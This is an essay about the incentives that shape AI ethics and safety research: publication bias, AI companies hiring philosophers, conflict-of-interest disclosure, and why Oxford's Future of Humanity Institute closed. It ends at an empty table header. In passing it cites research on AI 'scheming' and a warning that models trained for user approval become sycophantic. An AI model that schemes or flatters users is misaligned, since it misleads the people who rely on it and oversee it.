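Incentives can affect a discipline's conclusions as well as its topics. Königs (2025) argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* that the way AI ethics is organised pressures its members to portray AI critically. He thinks the resulting picture is one-sided and that people should be sceptical of it.

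According to the essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an article about AI is far more likely to get published if it criticises the technology than if it praises it, and philosophers win grants largely by describing ethical problems that need more research.

Such a filter can mislead readers even if every published paper is correct. Suppose ethicists study 100 uses of AI, half of them harmful and half harmless. If journals accept a fifth of the papers that report harm but only a twentieth of those that report none, they will publish ten that report harm and two or three that don't. About 80% of the published papers will then report harm, although only half of the uses were harmful.

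The essay adds that academics have personal reasons to dislike AI. Chatbots have forced them to redesign their courses and may lower their status as experts. It cites Paul Bloom's suggestion that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. The essay's author is openly enthusiastic about AI, so either side could be accused of motivated reasoning.

A large share of critical papers would not prove bias, just as medical journals' focus on disease does not prove bias. A better test would be to send journals two equally well-argued versions of a paper with opposite conclusions and compare how often each is accepted.

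Königs's argument also makes the early neglect of superintelligence harder to explain. If ethicists get credit for finding dangers, they had a strong reason to write about the largest danger anyone had proposed. Perhaps they get credit only for dangers that reviewers already take seriously, such as biased software. If so, the same incentive may lead philosophers to exaggerate existential risk now that more reviewers take it seriously.

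### Leaving the journals

Many AI safety researchers have avoided these pressures by working in non-profits or on their own and publishing online. Much of their work appears on the forum LessWrong and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked such researchers why they did not publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

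*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on another forum, defends universities, though it admits that they are bureaucratic and slow, that they encourage people to race for publications, and that peer review is often poor. It argues that writing for publication forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, that universities provide mentors and feedback, and that the public relies on universities to tell science from "quackery".

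Transformer makes a similar point about trust, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. The survey does not show that peer review explains that confidence, but researchers who want governments to act on their warnings can hardly do without peer review.

Researchers who work in a closed circle also risk repeating what others have already done. Mechanistic interpretability, a popular topic in AI safety, is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to this topic tend to reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues.

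Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that most reports of scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect very powerful AI soon, and who may therefore read too much into what they see. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research, so Transformer had little to gain by criticising the field.

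Readers of the forum essay raised two main objections. One wrote that universities might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10". He also thought that the need to publish pushes researchers towards current systems and small, quick problems, and away from the central difficulties. The author replied that even aiming at a slightly wrong target would be better than the present situation, in which people can measure little progress.

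The objection about speed is weak for long-horizon research. A three-month review adds about 4% to a six-year project, and the researcher can post the paper online while she waits. The objection about small problems is much stronger, since the philosopher on a three-year contract does have an incentive to choose them. But it applies to short contracts as much as to universities, and a non-profit with one year of funding would have the same problem.

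Another reader suggested choosing between universities, companies and non-profits case by case. He doubted that endowing a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence would help, because he thought the university would take the money, let its professors continue their existing work, and use the word "safety" in the press release.

Companies put pressure on their researchers not to find fault with AI, the opposite of the pressure a philosopher might face. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts closely for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to put a lot of work into something the company may not let them publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about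 its downsides.

AI safety has become more popular in computer science. Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", but Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author explained the appeal of mechanistic interpretability this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Concern for their careers once kept students away from safety topics, but it may now lead them to choose one.

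### Doubt or self-interest

Academics may also have neglected superintelligence because they honestly doubted that it was worth studying. Conitzer gives some good reasons for this doubt. After victories like the one at chess, which owed little to general techniques, AI researchers reasonably concluded that the hard problems lay elsewhere and that several necessary components were still missing.

Conitzer also thought that people could not accurately predict AI as far ahead as the end of the century. Going back the same number of years from 2016 leads to a time before Turing's founding paper of 1936. Astronomers can make reasonable predictions about asteroids over such a period, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

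Etzioni's 2016 poll suggests that much of the doubt was sincere. Few of the Fellows expected superintelligence soon, and they answered anonymously, so they had little to fear from giving an unpopular answer. Selman's account also supports this, since he attributed the field's later change of mind mainly to progress in machine perception. But Musk's grants arrived at about the same time, so the incentives had improved as well.

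But doubt does not explain why so few people worked on the problem. Someone who thinks a disaster unlikely can still want a few colleagues to look into it, as Chalmers did. Many of the computer scientists in Michie's 1973 survey saw a substantial risk of machines taking over. They could say so in a questionnaire without harming their careers, but spending ten years on the problem could have set them back badly.

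They may also have thought that they could not achieve anything useful, which Conitzer mentions as a motive alongside the wish for colleagues' respect. If the wish for respect had been the main obstacle, we would expect many of them to have turned to superintelligence after getting tenure, but few did. This is only weak evidence that incentives were not the sole cause, because tenured professors still need grants, and people who have spent twenty years on one kind of problem may be unable or unwilling to start on another.

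For philosophers, the best evidence is the response to Chalmers's article. Most of the academic philosophers who commented on it were not firmly for or against its conclusion. They still saw a point in the question, and were willing to write about it once a journal was ready to publish them.

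## Philosophy departments and the AI companies that hire from them

In 2013 there were hardly any academic jobs for philosophers who worked on AI. By 2025 about one in six job advertisements from philosophy departments mentioned AI, and AI companies were hiring philosophers too. More philosophers can now make a living by thinking about AI, but how many of them will study superintelligence, and how freely, depends on who employs them and what they are hired to do.

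### One advertisement in six

In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, studied advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world. He used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search advertisements from 2013 to 2026 for "AI" and related terms, such as machine learning, neural networks and robotics. The share that mentioned such terms rose from roughly 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025.

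The share of advertisements that mention AI peaked in 2020, fell, and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter thinks the release of GPT-3, an early large language model, helps to explain the peak, and that the pandemic explains the fall. Universities advertised about as many AI posts in 2021 and 2022 as before, but the share fell because they advertised more posts of other kinds as hiring recovered.

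Lassiter checked samples by hand to estimate the errors in his keyword search. He estimates that about 11% of the advertisements he counted had no real connection with AI, and that he missed about 2% because they used phrases such as "algorithmic fairness" that were not on his list. He treats each year's figure as uncertain by 10–15%, which would put the 2025 share between about 14% and 18%.

Lassiter's counts may be too low overall, although he suspects they are slightly too high. The 11% wrongly included is a share of the advertisements he counted, but the 2% wrongly left out seems to be a share of the much larger number he didn't count, since he estimates that 100 to 280 are missing. He would need to have counted about 900 advertisements to have wrongly included even 100. The upward trend is real either way, and removing the wrongly included advertisements would make it steeper, because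 most of them date from before 2019.

A job advertisement can mention AI without being about superintelligence. The specialisations Lassiter lists within philosophy and AI include ethics, mind, logic and the philosophy of computation. The London School of Economics advertised an assistant professorship "with focus on AI" that required research with a substantial connection to AI, which it said it would interpret broadly. LSE's *Open Position* (2025) lists examples including AI and the philosophy of science, AI and logic, and AI and the philosophy of law. Someone who studies whether courts should trust evidence from a machine could fit that description as well as someone who studies the treacherous turn. Posts mainly about superintelligence are probably a small part of the 16%, though someone hired to teach AI ethics may turn to superintelligence after getting tenure.

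Lassiter also found that more than half of the AI posts since 2015 have been junior, a category in which he includes tenure-track jobs, fixed-term jobs and postdoctoral fellowships. He concludes that departments see AI as a long-term investment. The proportion of junior posts is weak evidence of this, because universities advertise many junior posts in every subject and some of these are temporary. Better evidence is that 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term jobs outnumbered tenure-track ones. A department that offers a tenure-track job in AI expects to want the subject taught for decades.

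### Leiter's worry about weak appointments

Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who once asked why people could not pull the plug on a superintelligence, predicted on his blog, Leiter Reports, that the boom would lead to "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have real expertise in AI. He put the share of advertisements mentioning AI at more than 20%, higher than Lassiter's figure for 2025.

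Expertise is probably scarce. Meyer, in *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing*, a blog post about a New York Times article, reports David Chalmers as saying that demand for philosophers with AI training now exceeds supply. But a shortage of experts need not lead to weak appointments. A department can hire a good decision theorist who is willing to learn how language models work, and she may do better work on AI than someone who has written only about AI. Weak appointments are most likely when a department needs to be able to say it has an AI specialist more than it needs the research.

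Some departments do seem to be under that kind of pressure. *The Demand for “AI & Philosophy” Hires & Expertise*, an earlier post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that administrators wanted to use the topic's popularity to attract students and research money. A graduate student who commented on Lassiter's analysis had heard from a senior philosopher in Britain that his department was looking to hire because students were asking for a course on philosophy and AI. Another reader objected that this does not explain why the advertisements ask for research expertise, since a philosopher can teach a course on AI without specialising in it. If he is right, some departments are making appointments that could last thirty years to cover a course their existing staff could teach.

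Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, thought much of the hiring was "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI became comparable to other areas of applied philosophy such as bioethics.

Suppose universities have 1,000 philosophy posts, fill 40 of them each year, and eventually want 50 people who specialise in AI. If they start with none and make one in six new appointments in AI, they will have 50 specialists in seven or eight years. After that, replacing those who leave will take only about two appointments a year, or 5% of appointments. So while a field is growing, its share of job advertisements can be much larger than its eventual share of posts.

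If Weinberg is right that departments are catching up, the share should fall within the next decade or so. If it stays at one in six, AI specialists will eventually hold about a sixth of all posts, a much bigger change than he described. The figures up to 2025 fit both possibilities.

### From Illinois to Anthropic

AI companies hired philosophers long before the present boom. Cycorp, which spent decades trying to give a computer common sense by writing facts in formal logic, employed philosophers as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, worked there for a year after his doctorate. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), he recalled that the company mainly cared whether he could express statements and chains of reasoning in logic.

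Companies now want philosophers for other things, and some are hiring established academics:

- Ben Levinstein, who works on epistemology and decision theory, was a tenured associate professor at the University of Illinois. He took leave to work at Anthropic and decided to stay there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*.
- Harvey Lederman announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". He was on leave from the University of Texas and teaching at New York University, where he said he would continue to teach.
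- Henry Shevlin of Cambridge went to Google DeepMind to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI, as he told the public in an announcement quoted by the Observer.

Leiter asked whether Levinstein was the first tenured philosopher to leave a university for an AI company. A reader pointed out that Lisa Miracchi Titus had already given up tenure to work at Meta. But many of the best-known philosophers at AI companies did not leave permanent academic posts to work there. Amanda Askell came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation.

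The AI companies employ few philosophers, but the number is growing. By July 2026 Daily Nous had named five at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, not counting Shevlin, and thought DeepMind probably had others. Meyer puts the number at half a dozen or more at each company. One of the five at DeepMind is Adam Bales, who co-wrote the survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

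Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, described the scale of departures from philosophy departments as a "haemorrhaging" in an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Brian Leiter called this "obviously nonsense" in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, a post on Leiter Reports. He argued that even if a handful leave for AI companies, there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them, and said it would be nice to have actual figures.

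Leiter is right about philosophy as a whole, since a dozen or so names are not a haemorrhage. But a surplus of people with doctorates does not help a department that has lost its only expert on AI, and Leiter himself thinks such experts are rare. Suppose a profession of 5,000 includes 100 AI specialists, and ten of them leave. The profession has lost 0.2% of its members but 10% of its AI specialists. Floridi's word "haemorrhage" may fit the loss of specialists, though he gives no figures for that either.

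Press coverage makes the demand look larger than it is. The Economist reported that 7% of American computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 5.1% of philosophy graduates. Those figures cover the whole job market, and most of the graduates have only a first degree, whereas the philosophers at Anthropic and DeepMind mostly have doctorates. Daily Nous summed up the news that AI companies were hiring philosophers as "Sort of" when it introduced a guest post by Aaron Kagan, a philosopher who has worked at several technology firms. The post's title, *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, suggests that Kagan finds the coverage misleading.

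Robert Long, a philosopher who runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems, told the Observer that jobs at AI companies alone were unlikely to change the job market dramatically. He expected more from the growth of research centres on AI and ethics, but thought the market would still be very difficult for many people. A Daily Nous reader who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics said most company jobs he came across required practical programming experience, which he didn't have.

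### What Gabriel could change

A company post probably pays better than a university post, and for a philosopher on a three-year contract any secure job is a large gain. It may also let her examine models that nobody outside the company can use. Unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, she may be able to go back to an agent's logs whenever she has a new idea.

Company posts also deal more directly with superintelligence than most academic posts do. Shevlin's job includes readiness for AGI and Lederman's is in alignment, so neither has to persuade a journal or a hiring committee that the topic is respectable.

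Iason Gabriel's career shows how much influence such a post can bring. He was teaching political theory at Oxford in 2017 when a friend suggested he apply to DeepMind. According to 虎嗅网's *伊阿宋·加布里埃尔* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by Robert P. Baird, Gabriel argued in a 2020 paper that alignment is an ethical and political problem as well as a technical one, because somebody has to choose whose values to build in.

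Gabriel also thought that the technology suited some moral theories better than others. Training adjusts a system to get the highest possible score. This fits utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, much better than it fits theories based on rights or virtues. If a right is absolute, no amount of benefit can justify violating it, but a training score normally lets a large enough gain make up for a loss elsewhere. Gabriel concluded that developers should stop looking for one correct set of values and design AI for a world where people will go on disagreeing.

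Gabriel later described alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A flattering chatbot, for instance, may please the user and profit the developer while making public debate worse. DeepMind's technical staff have used this framework to analyse how their models should behave. His team also warned early that fluent language would lead users to treat models as people without noticing, and that training models to win users' approval would make them sycophantic. Google now requires its models not to pretend to be human.

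Gabriel and his colleagues could affect how a model talks to people, but there is little sign that they could affect whom Google sells it to or how fast. 虎嗅网 reports that Google has made its AI available to the American military for any lawful government use, although DeepMind had joined Google on the understanding that there would be no military uses. Some staff were unhappy. ChatGPT's success in 2022 had also drawn DeepMind, which used to resemble a research institute, into a commercial race.

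Anthropic decided differently in 2026, refusing to let the American government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026) quotes an interview in which the philosopher Oisín Keohane pointed this out. Both companies employ philosophers, so employing them does not determine what a company will do. Keohane said that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI "is overselling it".

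### The price of the job

How much freedom a philosopher gives up by working for an AI company depends on the company and on her subject. Gabriel published his 2020 paper while at DeepMind, so a company job does not always prevent someone from publishing criticism. But his paper was about how to align AI, not whether Google should build it. Publication checks like those at OpenAI can also discourage philosophers from starting papers that would be awkward for the company, which limits their freedom even if the company never blocks a paper.

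H. Mustafa Akyol (2026) argues in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?* that institutional pressure can do deeper damage by turning critical thinkers into "hinkers", who apply existing frameworks without asking whether those frameworks are legitimate. In his view, philosophers are most useful when they challenge an institution's aims and keep open the possibility that everyone is asking the wrong questions. An ethical audit cannot replace this questioning, because an auditor takes the company's rules for granted and checks only whether it has followed them.

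By Akyol's standard, a philosopher at an AI company should be able to ask whether the company ought to build superintelligence at all. The company can easily let her ask, but it has a strong reason not to act on the answer "no". The same is true when an engineer gives that answer, and nobody expects engineers to persuade their employer to close. This becomes a problem when the public takes the philosophers' presence as a sign that someone inside the company has settled the question impartially.

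One reader of Daily Nous raised the charge of ethics-washing, worrying that companies might employ philosophers to make the public more willing to accept their products. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith disagreed, telling the Observer that the companies were hiring good people who probe the issues, not "PR types". Shevlin was once his doctoral student, so Godfrey-Smith is not a neutral judge, but he also knows the quality of Shevlin's work better than most people do.

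Even if Godfrey-Smith is right about the philosophers, his answer does not settle the charge, which is about the company's motives. A company that wanted to look responsible would do better to hire a serious philosopher than a publicist. Better evidence would be cases in which the company followed a philosopher's advice to its own disadvantage. If Google gave up some users' affection by telling its models not to pose as people, that would count a little in its favour. Turning down a contract or delaying a release on a philosopher's advice would count for much more.

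### Who should disclose what

Philosophers who stay in universities can also have ties to companies. Samuel Elgin, for example, does some consulting for AI firms. He presents a model with a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its answer, and writes up how well it reasoned. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor says connections between industry and philosophy have grown greatly in the last five years.

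O'Connor and Craig Callender, another philosopher of science, wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose such ties. Their post *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) explains that a company can mislead people by paying for true results about something else. A drinks company, for instance, can draw attention away from soda by funding research on how exercise improves health. About 170 people had signed the letter when the post appeared.

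Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) describes disclosure norms in philosophy as "basically non-existent". This is a slight exaggeration, since the journal *Philosophy of Science* already requires every author to declare competing interests. Its proposal would require authors to disclose money from jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as ties that involve no money, such as unpaid consulting, close personal relationships with a company's employees, and free access to data or models.

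Access matters especially for research on superintelligence. A philosopher who depends on a company for early use of its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has never paid her. Her access may also make her paper better than one by someone who has used only the public versions. If she discloses her access, readers can take both the incentive and the possible advantage into account.

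In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar accepts that authors should disclose industry funding. He grants that readers can check a philosophical argument themselves but cannot see which questions the author left out or whether she chose weak objections to answer. But he thinks the letter misses a larger bias among academic critics of AI, who have the career incentives that Königs described. He adds that the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. He sees a few industry-funded enthusiasts as a small correction to a literature that is mostly hostile to AI.

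Callender replied that a small amount of biased work can do great harm. Most of the money for research linking tobacco to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, yet the industry still confused people for decades. He also said that a handful of scientists had a massive effect on climate change denial. Legislators who want a reason not to act need only one respectable-looking paper. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than company money does.

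Both biases could be real without cancelling out, because they may affect different questions. An academic critic may look too hard for bias in hiring software, while a philosopher paid by an AI company may avoid asking whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

It is also unclear which conclusion about superintelligence would serve a company's interests. A company might want research to find that the danger is small, since that would protect it from regulation. But Kumar points out that AI companies fund research on existential risk, and suggests this may serve them by making their technology look immensely powerful. A reader would learn from a disclosure that a company had an interest in the paper's subject, but not which conclusion it preferred.

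Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked what might come next. The letter's historical examples include journals that refused to review research funded by tobacco companies. Callender said he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, and there were options between disclosure and a ban. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money but puts it through a special review. A ban would be a bad idea in superintelligence research because it would exclude many of the people who have seen the most advanced systems.

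### What departments can still do

Universities train the philosophers whom AI companies hire. Askell studied at Oxford and New York University, and Shevlin earned his doctorate at the City University of New York. If the demand for philosophers who understand AI exceeds the supply, as Chalmers says, more company jobs will not help much until departments train more philosophers. The University of York offers a postgraduate course in the philosophy of AI and takes part in a doctoral programme on safe AI. A philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada said his university had created a master's degree in the ethics of AI to prepare graduates for jobs in industry and government.

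This makes the loss of a teacher more serious than it looks from the number of people hired. A professor who sees one student through a doctorate every two years will train fifteen in thirty years. A company that hires her early in her career gains one philosopher, but the field may lose up to fifteen she would have trained, unless someone equally good teaches them instead. Lederman's plan to continue teaching while working at Anthropic avoids part of this loss, though his students may have to ask which opinions he is free to share.

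Departments can also employ people who criticise the companies. A tenured professor can keep her job after writing that nobody should build a superintelligence. She is less independent if she relies on a company for consulting fees or access to models, or if her department needs the industry's money. But she can usually refuse these without losing her salary, which a company employee cannot do.

Large departments are also useful for their breadth. Nobody in 1990 could have known which parts of philosophy would matter to AI, and a company has little reason to pay someone to study Kant in case he turns out to be relevant. Lassiter found that advertisements for AI posts rarely draw on historical traditions or the older philosophy of technology, and only about 14% also mention the philosophy of technology. He thinks this will weaken future work, because those traditions contain ideas that could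 help people think about AI. One of his readers judged at a glance that there were more AI jobs in 2026 than aesthetics jobs in the previous ten years combined. If departments fund AI posts by giving up other specialisms, they will become more like the companies and lose some of the breadth that makes them useful.

The same reader feared that even a short fad would change research for a long time, since the people hired during the boom will publish on AI and train students who do the same. But that persistence is also an advantage for a question that may take decades to answer. DeepMind's priorities changed within months of ChatGPT's release, whereas a philosopher who gets tenure at thirty-five can still be working on the same problem at sixty-five, when companies and journals may have turned to other topics.

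Whether she does so depends on why she took it up. Another reader advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI by publishing enough on it to claim it as a specialism, then return to whatever they liked once hired. Departments that hire people who follow this advice will list AI specialists on their staff but have few philosophers still working on superintelligence when the interest fades.

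## How long-term research institutes are funded, and why some closed

A tenured philosopher can spend thirty years on one question, but Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford usually gave its researchers contracts of two or three years. It closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent, so a lack of funding does not fully explain why it closed.

### Who can end a post

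A researcher depends on both her funder and her employer. In a university these are often different, and either may be able to end her post.

| Type of funding | Who can end the post, and when |
|---|---|
| Endowed chair, which the income from an invested gift pays for | The university, but normally only for serious misconduct or in a drastic reorganisation. It chooses a successor when the holder leaves. |
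| Tenured post, which comes out of a department's ordinary budget | The university, on similarly narrow grounds. When the holder leaves, the department can hire a specialist in something else. |
| Programme grant for a set project and period | The post ends when the grant does, unless the funder renews it. |
| Soft money from a few donors | The donors, by not giving again, or the university, by refusing the money or not renewing the contract. |
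| Fellowship | The post ends on a date agreed at the start, whatever the fellow has found by then. |
| Post at an independent non-profit | The managers, at whatever notice the contract requires, or the donors, once the reserves run out. |

Tenure protects only the person who holds it, but an endowed chair can also protect a subject if the donor writes that subject into the terms of the gift.

Endowments are expensive, though. If a researcher costs £80,000 a year, an institute with £13.3 million, the size of FHI's largest grant, could employ about 33 researchers for five years. If it invested the money and spent 4% a year, it could employ only six or seven, but indefinitely. A donor who expects superintelligence within ten years has a good reason to prefer that the institute spend the money over five years.

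Fellowships are cheaper and can bring new people into a field. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran one for philosophers in 2023. But a fellow soon needs another job, and if she hopes for one in a philosophy department, she still has to think about what hiring committees want.

Some people combine a secure post with a temporary one. The economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to direct Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, also leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. If a centre like his lost its grants, its director would still have a job, but junior researchers paid from those grants might not.

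### From three years to nineteen

FHI began with a gift to Oxford as a whole. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), reports that Bostrom had heard of Martin's plans and made his case to the university's development office. The institute was based in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which Bostrom already belonged.

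The funding covered three years. Anders Sandberg, who joined the institute in January 2006, lists the main sums it received in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He acknowledges that he is an insider and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

| Period | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through what is now the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
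| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

In the institute's first few years, Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they did some work mainly because it was funded. A European Union project on human enhancement took up much of their time. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, but Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose. Amlin later funded research on whether insurers that use the same catastrophe models might all make the same errors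 at once. This was a sensible question about risk, but Sandberg says it was not a natural fit for the institute.

AI became central partly by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. If a funder had held Bostrom to his original plan, he would have written a less important book.

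After the book's success the institute became much richer. The two grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, make up about two thirds of the money in the table. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts the foundation's total support at over $20 million by July 2022. Sandberg valued the money especially because it came without restrictions. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, including a biosafety team and a group on AI governance (how governments and companies should manage AI). Its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to explore.

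FHI kept its contracts short on purpose. According to Sandberg, it is practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so letting a contract run out was the only way to part with someone who did not suit the institute. He thinks it offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired.

This allowed Bostrom to take risks on unusual people, but it made FHI an uncertain place to begin a six-year project. Someone on a three-year contract needs one renewal to finish, so her chance is about 30%. On two-year contracts she needs two renewals, and if each has a 30% chance, her chance of finishing is only 9%. The real figure was probably higher than 9%, since someone who suited FHI after two years would probably still suit it after four. FHI also valued good ideas more than publications, so a researcher could work on a long question without hurting her chances of renewal.

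### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money, according to the closing statement on the institute's website. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says negotiations occasionally produced an exception.

For an institute with short contracts, a hiring freeze is close to a slow closure. Suppose an institute has 40 people on two-year contracts, 20 of which end each year, and it renews 30% of those. Without new staff, it would shrink to 26 people in the first year. FHI did not shrink quite so fast, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size. The AI governance group, by then its largest team, had left the university in 2021 to escape what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions.

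The senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could have kept control of the research and handed the management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the Faculty of Physics or left the university altogether. Ough reports that staff valued the connection with Oxford too much to want to leave, and suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to Physics.

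In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, the same method FHI had used to choose its staff. This let the faculty close the institute without dismissing permanent employees. The following March, an IT worker told Lewis Hammond, one of the researchers, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute shut on 16 April 2024.

### Who was to blame

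Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Everyone from FHI Ough interviewed believed the freezes were meant to stifle the institute's work.

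The delays hindered research. Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave, and wanted to extend it to the whole world and to later waves. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the extension never happened because the university found the money too difficult to accept, in part because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

The university has said much less. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In a second statement, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* in the student newspaper Cherwell. (The quoted phrase in the headline comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic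 of the institute.) Oxford gave no reason in either statement. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to speak to Ough.

The best evidence against FHI comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021, he wrote a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought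 the letter was well-meaning, but said that it reached the faculty and set FHI back by about a year.

Sandberg concedes part of this. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics, seriously misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take some of its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than the complaints about bureaucracy, because he had good reason to leave them out of a farewell to his own institute.

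Sandberg attributes the unspent grant partly to the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, which is close to the reason the university gave Bostrom. An institute of 40 people that loses 14 a year has to make 14 appointments a year to stay the same size, while a faculty of 40 permanent staff who each stay for thirty years has to make only one or two. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it. Even a friendly administrator would have struggled with this, but it does not explain why the faculty also restricted fundraising.

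Another explanation is that FHI and the faculty wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom made a similar complaint about hiring. He said the faculty expected to hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and then hire a replacement when that person retired forty years later, whereas FHI wanted to change its topics as it learned more.

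By then, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Anyone who wants several disciplines to study superintelligence together can expect this problem, because university departments normally judge candidates by the standards of their own subject.

Scandal is a weaker explanation. In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email, along with an apology, in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was about to release the email. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

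The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have caused it. The email may have made the institute harder to save, though. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues while he was suspended, and staff say the university refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone except its director. Oxford told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The decision about contracts came after the investigation had ended in his favour, which is consistent with Oxford's statement but does not prove it.

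The poor relationship with the faculty explains the closure better than the scandal does, and much better than a shortage of money. It is still unclear how much each side is to blame for that relationship, because the faculty has never given its own detailed account.

### Three institutes from one faculty

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same faculty and started with money from the same foundation. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* reports its start-up funding. The AI governance group that left FHI, now an independent non-profit called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is also comparable.

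| Institute | Dates | Host | Early funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
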